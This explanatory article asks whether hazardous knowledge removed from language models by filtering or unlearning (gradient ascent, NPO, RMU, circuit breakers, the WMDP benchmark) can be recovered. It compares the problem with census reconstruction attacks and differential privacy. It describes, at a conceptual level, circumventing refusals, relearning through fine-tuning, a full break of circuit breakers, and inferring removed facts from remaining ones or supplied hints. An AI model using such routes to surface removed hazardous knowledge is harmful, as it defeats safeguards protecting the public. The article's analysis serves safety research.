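# Can hazardous knowledge removed from AI models be reconstructed from partial hints?

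## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns facts as well as grammar. A small share of those facts is hazardous knowledge, the term researchers use for information that could materially help someone cause mass harm, such as parts of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Developers have two ways of making a model without it. Data filtering leaves text on the subject out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, the chosen knowledge.

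Neither is guaranteed to work, because a missing fact can be inferred from related ones. Statistical agencies faced this problem long before language models existed. When they withheld a sensitive figure from a published table, readers could work it out from the totals. A language model has learned far more than one table contains, and it can make some of these inferences itself. Recovery, the return of supposedly removed knowledge in a model's answers, is therefore possible even when the removal seemed to go well. How likely it is depends partly on what "removed" means, and researchers use that word in at least three ways.

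### Where a model keeps a fact

Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable the model makes each possible continuation of a text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The dog barked at the", where a trained model may give "cat" a higher probability than "moon". Knowledge of a fact is also a matter of probability. If the model puts nearly all its probability on "German" after the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", then for practical purposes the model contains that fact.

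Lemley and Cooper point out that one can identify the particular 1s and 0s that make up an ordinary text file, but generally not those that hold a given piece of information in a model. The people who built the model typically don't know what it has retained or where.

For a while, two papers made removing knowledge from a model seem more feasible. A model passes text through a stack of layers, each with a feed-forward part that processes one position in the text at a time. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) conjectured that these parts work like a lookup memory, with "keys" that match patterns in the input and "values" that favour the words likely to follow. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) then reported that facts correspond to a localized computation in the middle feed-forward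 layers and can be edited there. If this were a complete account, a fact could be removed by finding its entry and deleting it.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that editing some layers can change a fact even when it seems to be stored in others, and that locating a fact doesn't help identify the best layer to edit.

A more recent experiment suggests why. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and modify), each on 2,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly. They paired every prompt with a twin that had a different name and answer. For example, they paired a prompt about Angela Merkel, with the answer "German", with the same prompt about Bill Gates. Then, layer by layer, they replaced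 the model's internal signals for the original name with those from the twin. If the answer stayed "German", the model did not need that layer. This left a minimal set of layers for each fact, on average about six in one model and eight in the other, often with gaps between them.

Hochman and colleagues then looked for a different set of layers that could do the same job, and found one in about 80 percent of cases in one model and 83 percent in the other. Their search was not exhaustive, so the true redundancy is probably higher. They don't know whether a model uses these backup paths in normal operation or whether the paths are leftovers of training, but even an unused path is a concern for someone trying to delete the fact.

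*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews the probing and editing work and still treats the feed-forward layers as a main place where facts are stored. These layers can hold most of a model's facts without storing any one fact in a single component. Anyone who wants to remove a fact therefore can't just delete one component. They have to retrain the model to behave differently, and the retraining may leave the fact in place.

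### Why refusal is not enough

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, and users regularly find wordings that get around the refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning the hazardous knowledge makes a model safer, because someone who gets past its refusals finds nothing useful. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train the refusals away.

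Unlearning first gained ground as a response to privacy law, particularly the right to have one's personal data erased. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of the field, separates methods meant to remove knowledge from methods that only suppress it, and suggests that data protection may require removal while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. That is plausible for a model that stays on the developer's servers, as long as the suppression withstands attempts to break it, but much less plausible for a model that people can download and alter.

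Filtering seems cleaner than unlearning because the model never trains on the hazardous material, but the developer has to decide what counts as hazardous before an expensive training run and then find all of it. Li and colleagues also object that most users of a model have no say in its training data, and that a determined person can put the missing knowledge back with further training. The second objection applies to unlearning too, for open-weight models. Li and colleagues have in mind a company that keeps its model to itself and lets customers adapt it through a controlled service, so the company can unlearn again after each adaptation.

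Much of this knowledge is dual-use, so removing it either way also hinders legitimate work. A model that cannot discuss computer attacks, for example, is less useful to people who defend against them. Li and colleagues propose that developers give the unlearned model to the public and the full one to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals.

### How unlearning works

Nearly all unlearning methods start from two collections of examples. The forget set, $D_f$, holds examples of the knowledge that should go, and the retain set, $D_r$, holds examples on which the model should perform as before. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the common aim as a single sum to minimise:

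$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell_f$ is a penalty for still having the unwanted knowledge, $\ell_r$ is a penalty for damage to everything else, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The retain penalty $\ell_r$ is usually either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a measure of how far the model's predictions on that set have drifted from the original model's. Methods differ mainly in how they define the forget penalty $\ell_f$.

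Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model gives the right answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and gradient ascent runs the same process backwards on the forget set by minimising

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training keeps earning a reward for making an answer less likely even after the model has stopped producing it. Cutting the probability from one in ten thousand to one in a million earns the same reward as cutting it from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. The extra training damages the rest of the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they ran gradient ascent on its own, the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and it began to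 write gibberish.

Their remedy, negative preference optimisation or NPO, adds a brake. It compares the current probability of the unwanted answer with the probability under the original model, $\pi_{ref}$:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This quantity does have a lower bound of zero. At the start, when the two probabilities are equal, NPO's gradient on each example is as large as gradient ascent's. Differentiating the formula shows that, with $\beta = 1$, NPO's gradient shrinks to about 18 percent of gradient ascent's once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and to about 2 percent at a hundredth. A smaller $\beta$ makes it shrink more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

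Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly with NPO. They also tested NPO on TOFU, in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth of the material, while NPO combined with a retain term gave reasonable results when the model had to forget half.

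Both of these methods act on the model's answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced, acts on what happens inside. As a model reads a text, each layer produces a set of activations, the numbers that it hands on to the next layer. Write $M_\theta(x)$ for the activations at some chosen layer. On the forget set, RMU trains the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]$$

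where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction, picked once and then kept fixed, and $c$ is a scaling factor. On the retain set it minimises the distance to the original model's activations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_{orig}(x) \rVert^2\right]$$

Text on a hazardous subject therefore produces a strong but meaningless signal that the later layers can't use, while other text is processed much as before. One attraction of this method is that the developer needs only a sample of writing on the subject, in the hope that the effect will spread to the rest of the subject.

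Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), a group that overlapped with the makers of RMU, extended the idea into circuit breaking in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They train on one set of texts that put the model into the internal states behind harmful answers, and on a retain set of ordinary texts. For the harmful texts, they replace RMU's fixed random target with a push to make the new activations at right angles to the original ones, so that as little as possible of the old signal survives. This is meant to derail a harmful answer while the model is producing it, however the user managed to ask for it. Averaged over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, one model's rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, with hardly any change in its conversational ability. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*,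 then reached a success rate of 100 percent with a modified version of one type of attack, so the original figures probably overstate the method's robustness. Interrupting an answer also doesn't establish that the facts behind it have left the weights.

Fan and colleagues, who compared twelve methods, identify another family, which trains the model to reply "I don't know" or decline when a question is about the forget set. This seems much like refusal training on a narrower subject.

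### A benchmark made of stand-ins

To test whether removal works for hazardous knowledge, researchers need questions about it, but publishing those questions would spread that knowledge. To try to avoid this, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark with the company Scale AI and a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners. The Center's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark* describes a first release of 4,157 questions. The current version has 3,668. The questions are all multiple-choice with four options, cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to write.

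The questions are proxies for dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues looked for knowledge that comes before the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it, on the theory that a model without this related knowledge will also lack the dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The team removed anything that a specialist flagged as sensitive and had the whole set assessed against US export controls.

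Li and colleagues argue that a model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks what it would need to help with an attack, but that a model that does well is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. Even a low score needs careful interpretation, because Fan and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores can overstate how much a model has forgotten.

RMU did well by this measure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning, where random guessing would score 25%. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stands in for everything the model should keep.

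| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

An older method that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B lowered the biosecurity score only to 59.5 and also lowered MMLU to 44.7. RMU also did damage that the MMLU average doesn't show. Scores dropped a lot on virology and computer security, the parts of MMLU closest to the removed subjects, so the method also removed introductory material that nobody had wanted to lose. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

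RMU, the unlearning method introduced in "The WMDP Benchmark," changes only three of a model's layers. The paper acknowledges that RMU may obfuscate knowledge more than it unlearns it, and Ren and colleagues accordingly classify it as suppression. A test score near chance is consistent with either suppression or removal.

### Three meanings of "removed"

Most technical papers start from a definition that compares the model with a hypothetical one trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Ren and colleagues write $p^*$ for the answers that the hypothetical model would give, and define unlearning as the search for a model whose answers $p_u$ are as close to $p^*$ as possible. Zhang and colleagues use the same standard. It is precise, and on a small test such as TOFU researchers can train the comparison model and measure the gap. Retraining a large commercial model this way would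 usually cost too much, which is why developers turn to unlearning.

In a more everyday sense, removing knowledge means that the model no longer recalls the fact when asked. Most tests, including WMDP, check for this. A model can meet this definition without meeting the retraining standard. When Li and colleagues attacked an RMU model with adversarial prompts on the removed subjects, it produced gibberish, whereas a model that had never read about those subjects would presumably write a fluent wrong answer or say that it didn't know.

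Removal can also mean that nobody can infer the fact from what the model still retains, and this meaning matters most for recovery. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this deep unlearning and illustrate it with an invented family. The fact to remove is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but someone could infer it from two other facts the model holds: Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross.

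Suppose that unlearning works perfectly on its target, and the model can no longer say how Wyatt is related to Camila. It still answers "Xavier" when asked for Camila's husband, and again when asked for Wyatt's father. The user can infer from these answers that Camila is probably Wyatt's mother, so the model fails a test of inference even though it passes a test of recall. Wu and colleagues treat this inference as a fixed rule. Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother, but a very good guess is often enough for someone trying to reconstruct a secret.

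In their notation, $K$ is everything the model held before, $U$ is what the unlearning took out, and $R$ is a set of rules for drawing conclusions. $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ is then everything that follows from what is left, including what is left itself. The unlearning of a fact $k$ is deep if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

To satisfy this for the Ross family, the developer also has to remove one of the two supporting facts, either the marriage or the father. Both are harmless by themselves, so removing either one slightly reduces the model's harmless knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as working backwards from effect to cause to find which premises to remove. That is easy with three facts, but in a real model the premises may be ordinary general knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has "forgotten" that Mount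 Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

The family example also exposes a weakness in the retraining standard, which sounds like the most demanding of the three. If the developer retrains from scratch and leaves out only the documents that name Wyatt as Camila's child, the new model matches $p^*$ exactly, because it defines $p^*$. But it still contains the facts about the marriage and the father, from which a user can infer that Wyatt is Camila's child. Retraining and data filtering are only as good as the choice of what to leave out. A model that was never trained on a certain record may satisfy privacy law, but someone worried about mass harm cares about what a user can get out of the model.

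A model can also fail to state a fact when asked for it directly but still use it to answer other questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a model that can no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent of his country. Nobody supplied his nationality, so the model most likely still has it.

### Four ways back

The most direct way to recover removed knowledge is through the model's weights. If unlearning has only suppressed the knowledge, a little further training may bring it back (researchers call this relearning), and so may other changes to the model. Deduction is another way, and it works even when the fact itself is gone, as long as enough supporting facts remain.

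A prompt can also help a model recover removed knowledge. It may contain a cue, such as the opening words of a forgotten poem, that helps the model produce the rest, or it may supply information directly, typed in by the user or fetched by a search tool. Even deep unlearning doesn't protect against supplied information. If the developer has removed the facts about both Camila's marriage and her child, a user who already knows whom she married can mention it, and the model can then deduce who her child is.

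Finally, a user can collect harmless answers, perhaps over many conversations, and combine them outside the model. Similarly, someone reading a table of counts can work out a hidden cell by subtracting the visible cells from the total.

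## How are suppressed records rebuilt from published statistics?

Statistical agencies collect answers from people and firms, usually under a promise of confidentiality, and then publish totals. Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods for publishing those totals while keeping individual answers confidential. The oldest method is to leave out names. *It's None of Their Damn Business* (Ruggles and Magnuson, 2023) traces the first such assurance in the United States census to 1840, when officials promised wary business owners that the published tables would carry no names. Fifty years earlier, officials had posted household returns in public places so that neighbours could correct them.

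Leaving out names doesn't protect the only dentist in a village if an agency publishes incomes by village and occupation. Agencies therefore also suppress cells, meaning they leave blank any figure that describes very few people.

### One blank cell is not enough

Suppose a table counts commuters in two towns by means of transport, and the agency's rules forbid publishing any count below six.

| | Car | Bicycle | Train | Total |
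|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 20 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Town B | 10 | 12 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 17 | 23 | 70 |

If the agency blanks only the 5, anyone can restore it from the rest of the row, since 40 − 20 − 15 = 5. If the agency also blanks the 15, the 5 can still be recovered from its column, since 17 − 12 = 5. The 5 therefore needs a second blank in its row and another in its column, and those two blanks must be protected in the same way. The smallest pattern that works is a rectangle of four blanks, for example the last two cells of both rows. Hiding harmless cells to protect a sensitive one is called complementary suppression.

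To see how much protection this gives, write $x$ for the number of cyclists in town A. The totals then fix the other three hidden cells:

$$\text{A, train} = 20 - x, \qquad \text{B, bicycle} = 17 - x, \qquad \text{B, train} = 3 + x$$

No count can be negative, so $x$ can be any whole number from 0 to 17, and 18 different tables fit the published figures. To protect a cell that covers five people, the agency also hides three harmless cells covering 35. A rectangle that used the car column instead would give the same range but hide harmless cells covering 42 people. In a real publication, with thousands of linked cells, finding the safe pattern that hides the least harmless data is a serious computing problem, and researchers on unlearning have encountered a related one, the minimum cut.

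The protection also depends on what the reader already knows. If the railway company mentions that 15 people commute by train from town A, then $20 - x = 15$, so $x$ is 5 and the reader can calculate the other two cells. This one outside hint undoes all three complementary suppressions, and the agency could not have prevented it.

### Trackers

By the 1970s researchers could also query a database directly and get totals back. The obvious safeguard was to refuse any query that matched too few records. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* gives the usual form of the rule. In a database of $N$ records, the system answers only if the number of matching records is at least some minimum $k$ and at most $N - k$. The upper limit matters because a user could otherwise ask about everyone, then about everyone except one person, and subtract.

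A rule against reporting on groups below a minimum size still fails to protect individual records. Suppose a club has 100 members, the minimum is five, and a user knows that exactly one member is a Norwegian dentist. The system won't report whether that person owns a boat. But it will report that eight dentists own boats and that seven dentists who are not Norwegian own boats, because both groups are large enough. The difference is one, so the user learns that the Norwegian dentist owns a boat.

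The extra description added to turn a forbidden question into a permitted one is called a tracker. The one above works only if the user already knows something about the person, but a general tracker works for anybody. Suppose that half the members are women, and that the dentist is a man who owns a boat. The user asks how many members are either women or Norwegian dentists with boats, and gets 51, then asks how many are either men or Norwegian dentists with boats, and gets 50. The two questions count the dentist twice and every other member once, so the forbidden answer is the sum, 101, minus the 100 members, which is 1.

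Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* that users can almost always get data on small groups in this way, although many designers had believed that refusing queries about small groups would keep individual records confidential. *Secure Databases* (1979) attributes the problem to safeguards that keep no history of the information already given out. They check each answer separately, without considering what the answers reveal together.

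A system can audit its users by keeping a history of their questions. The survey by Adam and Wortmann (1989) lists auditing among the ways of restricting questions, alongside cell suppression and limits on group size. Auditing works only if the system knows who is asking, because two users can each ask half of the questions and combine the answers. The main alternative to restricting questions is to answer all of them but make the answers slightly wrong.

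### How much noise is enough?

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how wrong the answers have to be. They reduced a database to a row of $n$ secret bits, $d_1, \dots, d_n$, one for each person. A bit might record whether that person has ever failed a driving test. A question picks out a subset $q$ of the people and asks how many of them have a 1:

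$$\sum_{i \in q} d_i$$

The system returns this count with an error of at most $E$. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to rebuild the withheld records from what the system has released.

Suppose first that the system answers the question for every possible subset. The attacker looks for a row of bits $c$ that fits all the answers to within $E$. At least one exists, because the true database fits. Any such row differs from the true database in at most $4E$ places.

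To prove this, let $S$ be the set of people who have a 1 in the true database and a 0 in the attacker's version. The system has answered every question, including the one about exactly this set. The true count for $S$ is $|S|$, and the count in the attacker's version is 0. The published answer is within $E$ of both counts, so $|S| \le 2E$. The same argument applies to the people who have a 0 in the true database and a 1 in the attacker's version, so together the two groups contain at most $4E$ people. The attacker doesn't need to know which people are in $S$, because any version that is too far from the truth conflicts with at least one published answer.

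With 1,000 people and errors of up to 50, or 5 percent, the attacker gets at least 800 of the secrets right. But $n$ people form $2^n$ subsets, an astronomically large number even for a few hundred people. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) calls this an extreme scenario of marginal practical relevance.

The second result, which Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, is more practical. The attacker only has to ask about a number of random subsets proportional to $n$. The attacker then uses linear programming, a standard technique, to find a list of fractions between 0 and 1 that fits the answers, and rounds each fraction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. With high probability, the number of mistakes is at most of order $E^2$.

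The square comes from how random subsets behave. If two databases disagree about $m$ people, their counts for a random subset typically differ by something of order $\sqrt{m}$, much as the numbers of heads and tails in $m$ coin tosses do. A reconstruction that fits all the answers has counts within $2E$ of the true ones, so $m$ can't be much larger than $E^2$. The attack therefore succeeds whenever the error is well below $\sqrt{n}$. For a million people, that threshold is of order 1,000, or 0.1% of the population. Noise well below this, which most users of the statistics would hardly notice, gives almost no protection against someone who asks enough questions.

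Noise above the threshold defeats this attack but doesn't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a system that secretly throws away a random half of its records and answers from the rest, scaling the counts up. Its errors are about as large as the theorem requires, and nobody can reconstruct the discarded half, but the people in the other half may be completely exposed.

According to Cohen and colleagues, the attack can still work efficiently if only three quarters of the answers are accurate, and the questions don't have to be random. Questions about ordinary combinations, such as "blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August", can be enough. However, some kinds of table, including simple histograms, allow privacy with much less noise. *Anonymization*, a review, describes a more serious limitation of later attacks of this type, which is that the attacker must already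 know everything in the records except the one secret attribute. Agencies also decide which tables to publish. It was not obvious that the theorem would matter for a real publication, and the review identifies only one documented case in which it did.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

In that case, the US Census Bureau attacked its own published statistics. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) describe the attack in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people. Many of the tables covered individual census blocks, the smallest areas on the Bureau's maps, which can have a single resident. Before making the tables, the Bureau had swapped some households between locations to protect unusual ones. It considered the resulting file of individual records too sensitive to publish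 without much stronger protections, such as releasing only a 10 percent sample and naming no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It did not apply these stronger protections to the tables because it assumed that totals reveal less than individual records.

Abowd and colleagues tested that assumption with 34 of the 180 sets of tables. They tried to rebuild every person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (in this census, whether the person is Hispanic). For a block with one resident, this takes no computing. One table gives the resident's race, another the sex and age band, and a third the ethnicity, so combining them produces a record that no single table contains. For larger blocks, the team turned every published count into an equation about how many people of each kind live there, then used commercial software to search for whole numbers of people that satisfy all the equations. They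 took the first solution the software found for each area.

They then compared the rebuilt records with the real census answers. The block tables mostly give age in bands, such as 25 to 29, so the comparison uses both exact ages and bands.

| Percentage of records that agree with the real answers | Exact age | Age band |
|---|---|---|
| The Bureau's swapped file, from which it made the tables | 96.3 | 96.4 |
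| Reconstruction from 34 sets of tables | 46.6 | 91.9 |

On the banded measure, the reconstruction is nearly as accurate as the confidential file that the Bureau had refused to release.

An outsider can't make this comparison without the real answers, but can often tell that a reconstruction is right. For each block, Abowd and colleagues used software to calculate the largest possible difference between any two sets of records that fit the tables. The difference was zero in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Only one set of records fits the tables in those blocks, so it must match the Bureau's swapped file, at least when ages are grouped into bands. An earlier run with 32 of the 34 sets of tables had determined the records of about 83 million people, so adding the last two sets, both about race, determined the records of another 14 million.

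Rebuilt records have no names on them. Attaching names is a separate step called re-identification, and most of the argument about the census has been over this step. Abowd and colleagues matched the rebuilt records by block, sex and age to each of two lists of names and addresses, and copied the race and ethnicity from each record to the matching name. One list combined commercial databases from around 2010, which were not very accurate. The other came from the census itself and represented an attacker with excellent information.

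With the commercial list, Abowd and colleagues made 166 million matches, of which 68 million were correct. With the better list they made 268 million, of which 208.5 million were correct, or about three quarters of everyone they could check. A guess would often be right too, because most people live among neighbours of the same race and ethnicity. The researchers therefore compared the attack with two ways of guessing, and looked separately at people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common in their block. The narrowest group is those who are also the only person of their sex and age band in a block with just one possible reconstruction.

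| Percentage of matches with the right race and ethnicity | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, better list | Narrowest group, commercial list | Narrowest group, better list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2 | 77.9 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Guessing the commonest in the block | 45.9 | 76.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 39.9 | 66.3 | 20.9 | 20.2 |

Across the whole population, the reconstruction was more accurate than proportional guessing with both lists. Compared with the simplest guess, it was slightly more accurate with the better list and less accurate with the commercial one. For the narrowest group, the reconstruction was right about 19 times in 20, while the guesses were usually or nearly always wrong. That group has about 3.4 million people, roughly one percent of the population, and they are the people swapping was supposed to protect.

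### The dispute over the census

Krishnamurty Muralidhar, a specialist in data privacy at the University of Oklahoma, objected that the Bureau had relied on one reconstruction when vast numbers were possible. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, takes 13 men in one part of Wyoming who share a race, an ethnicity and the age band 25 to 29. The tables give the exact ages for the wider area (one man is 25, seven are 26, two are 27, two are 28 and one is 29) but not who lives in which block. The number of ways to share out the ages is

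$$\frac{13!}{1!\,7!\,2!\,2!\,1!} = 308{,}880$$

and each of them fits the published figures. Muralidhar then made ten reconstructions for all 338 men of that age band in the area, using an invented list of names because the real one is confidential. Each reconstruction, taken alone, matched names to between 76 and 81 percent of the records, much as the Bureau's had. But any two of them gave the same name to the same record only 16 percent of the time on average, and no record received the same name in all ten.

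This is a good argument against trusting a reconstructed exact age, and the Bureau's own 46.6 percent agreement on exact age supports it. It doesn't apply to the results that use age bands, because all 308,880 versions agree on every man's block, sex, race, ethnicity and age band, and differ only in how they distribute five adjacent ages. How much the possible databases differ matters more than how many there are. Abowd and colleagues measured this difference and found that, with age in bands, no solution for the whole country could differ from the Bureau's swapped file in more than 20.1 percent of its records. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) also argues that Muralidhar used the wrong version of the census data format and an unrepresentative block.

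In a later paper, *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), Muralidhar and the historian and demographer Steven Ruggles argue instead that reconstruction was even easier than the Bureau had claimed. They say anyone can reconstruct the records of more than 90 percent of the population by looking up a few tables and subtracting. In one New York block, for example, 44 women aged 22 to 24 are White and 43 are White and not Hispanic, so one is White and Hispanic. Since the Bureau could hardly have missed this in 2010, they infer that it had looked at the risk of re-identification and found it very small.

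Muralidhar and Ruggles object mainly to how the Census Bureau matched names to records. If ten women in a block have the same age band, race and ethnicity, the Bureau's procedure assigns their ten names to the ten identical records arbitrarily and counts all ten as correct, because every record has the right characteristics for every name. They call this circular. They calculate that only 17.4 percent of people are unique in their block by sex and age group, and argue that the Bureau should have counted only those people. They add that nobody has documented a real re-identification from the published census tables.

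The complaint undermines the totals in the tens and hundreds of millions, which were already hard to interpret after the comparison with guessing. It matters much less for the narrowest group, where each person is the only one in the block who fits, so no name has to be chosen arbitrarily. That leaves a small but real breach, which the agency that held the data demonstrated itself. There is no documented case of an outsider exploiting it.

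### Facts that hold in every version

Privacy researchers outside the Bureau still had to address the general form of Muralidhar's objection. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, restates it as a limit on the Dinur–Nissim theorem, arguing that an attacker can't always rebuild a unique database because many databases may be compatible with the same statistics. That is true, but an attacker may not need a unique database.

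In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) rebuilt census records with a program that starts from a random or roughly plausible dataset and adjusts it until its statistics come close to the published ones. The process involves chance, so each run produces a somewhat different dataset. They ran the program many times and ranked the rebuilt records by how often they appeared. The records that appeared most often were also the most likely to be in the real data.

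If each run were a fair draw from all the databases that fit the statistics, a record that appears in 90 percent of the runs would have a 90 percent chance of being real. The program's runs are not exactly fair draws, so ranking records by how often they appear is only a rule of thumb, though it worked well in the tests. Those tests used synthetic census records and data from another Census Bureau survey, and the attack generally beat guesses based on the make-up of the surrounding area. The attack ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

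In *Generate-then-Verify*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) looked for reconstructions that were certain rather than just probable. They used the census tables about households, which describe ten characteristics, including the size of the household, whether it rents, and the age and race of its head. These tables contain much less information relative to what they describe, and Muralidhar and Ruggles had predicted that such data would rarely have a unique solution. Consistent with that prediction, none of the 500 blocks Liu and colleagues tried, typically of about ten households, had a unique reconstruction.

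They then looked for statements that are true in every possible reconstruction of a block, such as "exactly one household here has four members, rents its home and has a head under 25." The software first produces up to 100 reconstructions and keeps only the statements that are true in all of them. For each remaining statement, it searches for a reconstruction that fits every published figure but makes the statement false. If none exists, the statement is certain, even if the rest of the block could be reconstructed in many ways.

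The small commuting table shows the same effect. With four cells hidden, 18 versions of the table are possible, and a reader can't be sure of any hidden cell. But in every version, the number of train commuters from town B is $3 + x$, where $x$ is the number of cyclists in town A, so it is at least three.

In about 40 percent of the blocks, Liu and colleagues could single out at least one household with certainty by eight of its ten characteristics, and in over 80 percent by six. They established all ten characteristics for only 13 of the 4,930 households. No block could be reconstructed completely, so a check for complete reconstruction alone would have rated all 500 blocks safe. Most of the statements they established would have been hard to guess, usually with less than a 2 percent chance of being true of a random group of households from the same area. Some came from published counts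 of exactly one, which plainly point to a single household. When the team withheld those counts in half of the blocks, the number of households singled out by six characteristics fell from 669 to 249. The team used synthetic records released by the Bureau as the truth, so the results show what can be inferred from tables of this kind without exposing identifiable families.

### Differential privacy

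An agency that can't foresee which figures people will combine, or what they already know, needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on either. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) describes the Dinur–Nissim result as the death knell of the usual methods and uses differential privacy instead. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, presents it as an answer to the old problem of disclosure control in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*.

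Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any published output. Let $M$ be a procedure that adds randomness before publishing, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ in a single record. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

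A small $\varepsilon$ means that the output would have been almost as likely without any one person's record. The standard way to protect a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with its spread set to $1/\varepsilon$. The probability of each result then falls by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ for every unit of distance from the true count. One person changes the true count by at most one, so they can't change any probability by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

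Suppose someone thinks a neighbour's record is equally likely to be in the database or not. A release with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can shift the odds from even to at most 1.11 to 1, a probability of about 52.5 percent. A hint like the railway company's may well reveal a lot about the neighbour, but the release can add only this much, whatever else the person knows. The guarantee covers what a person's own record adds, so it doesn't hide general facts about the population.

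The guarantee also has an exact rule for composition, the accumulation of disclosure when someone combines several releases that were acceptable individually. If two procedures use independent noise and have limits $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the probability of seeing a particular pair of outputs is the product of the two separate probabilities. One record can change the first by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ and the second by at most $e^{\varepsilon_2}$, so it can change the product by at most

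$$e^{\varepsilon_1} \cdot e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}$$

The limits add up. Ten releases at 0.1 have a combined limit of 1, which allows even odds to shift as far as 2.7 to 1, or a probability of about 73 percent. An agency can therefore set a total in advance, often called a privacy budget, and stop releasing statistics when it reaches it. The running total reflects past releases, which the safeguards of the 1970s did not take into account. It also covers all users together, so they can't get around the limit by pooling their answers.

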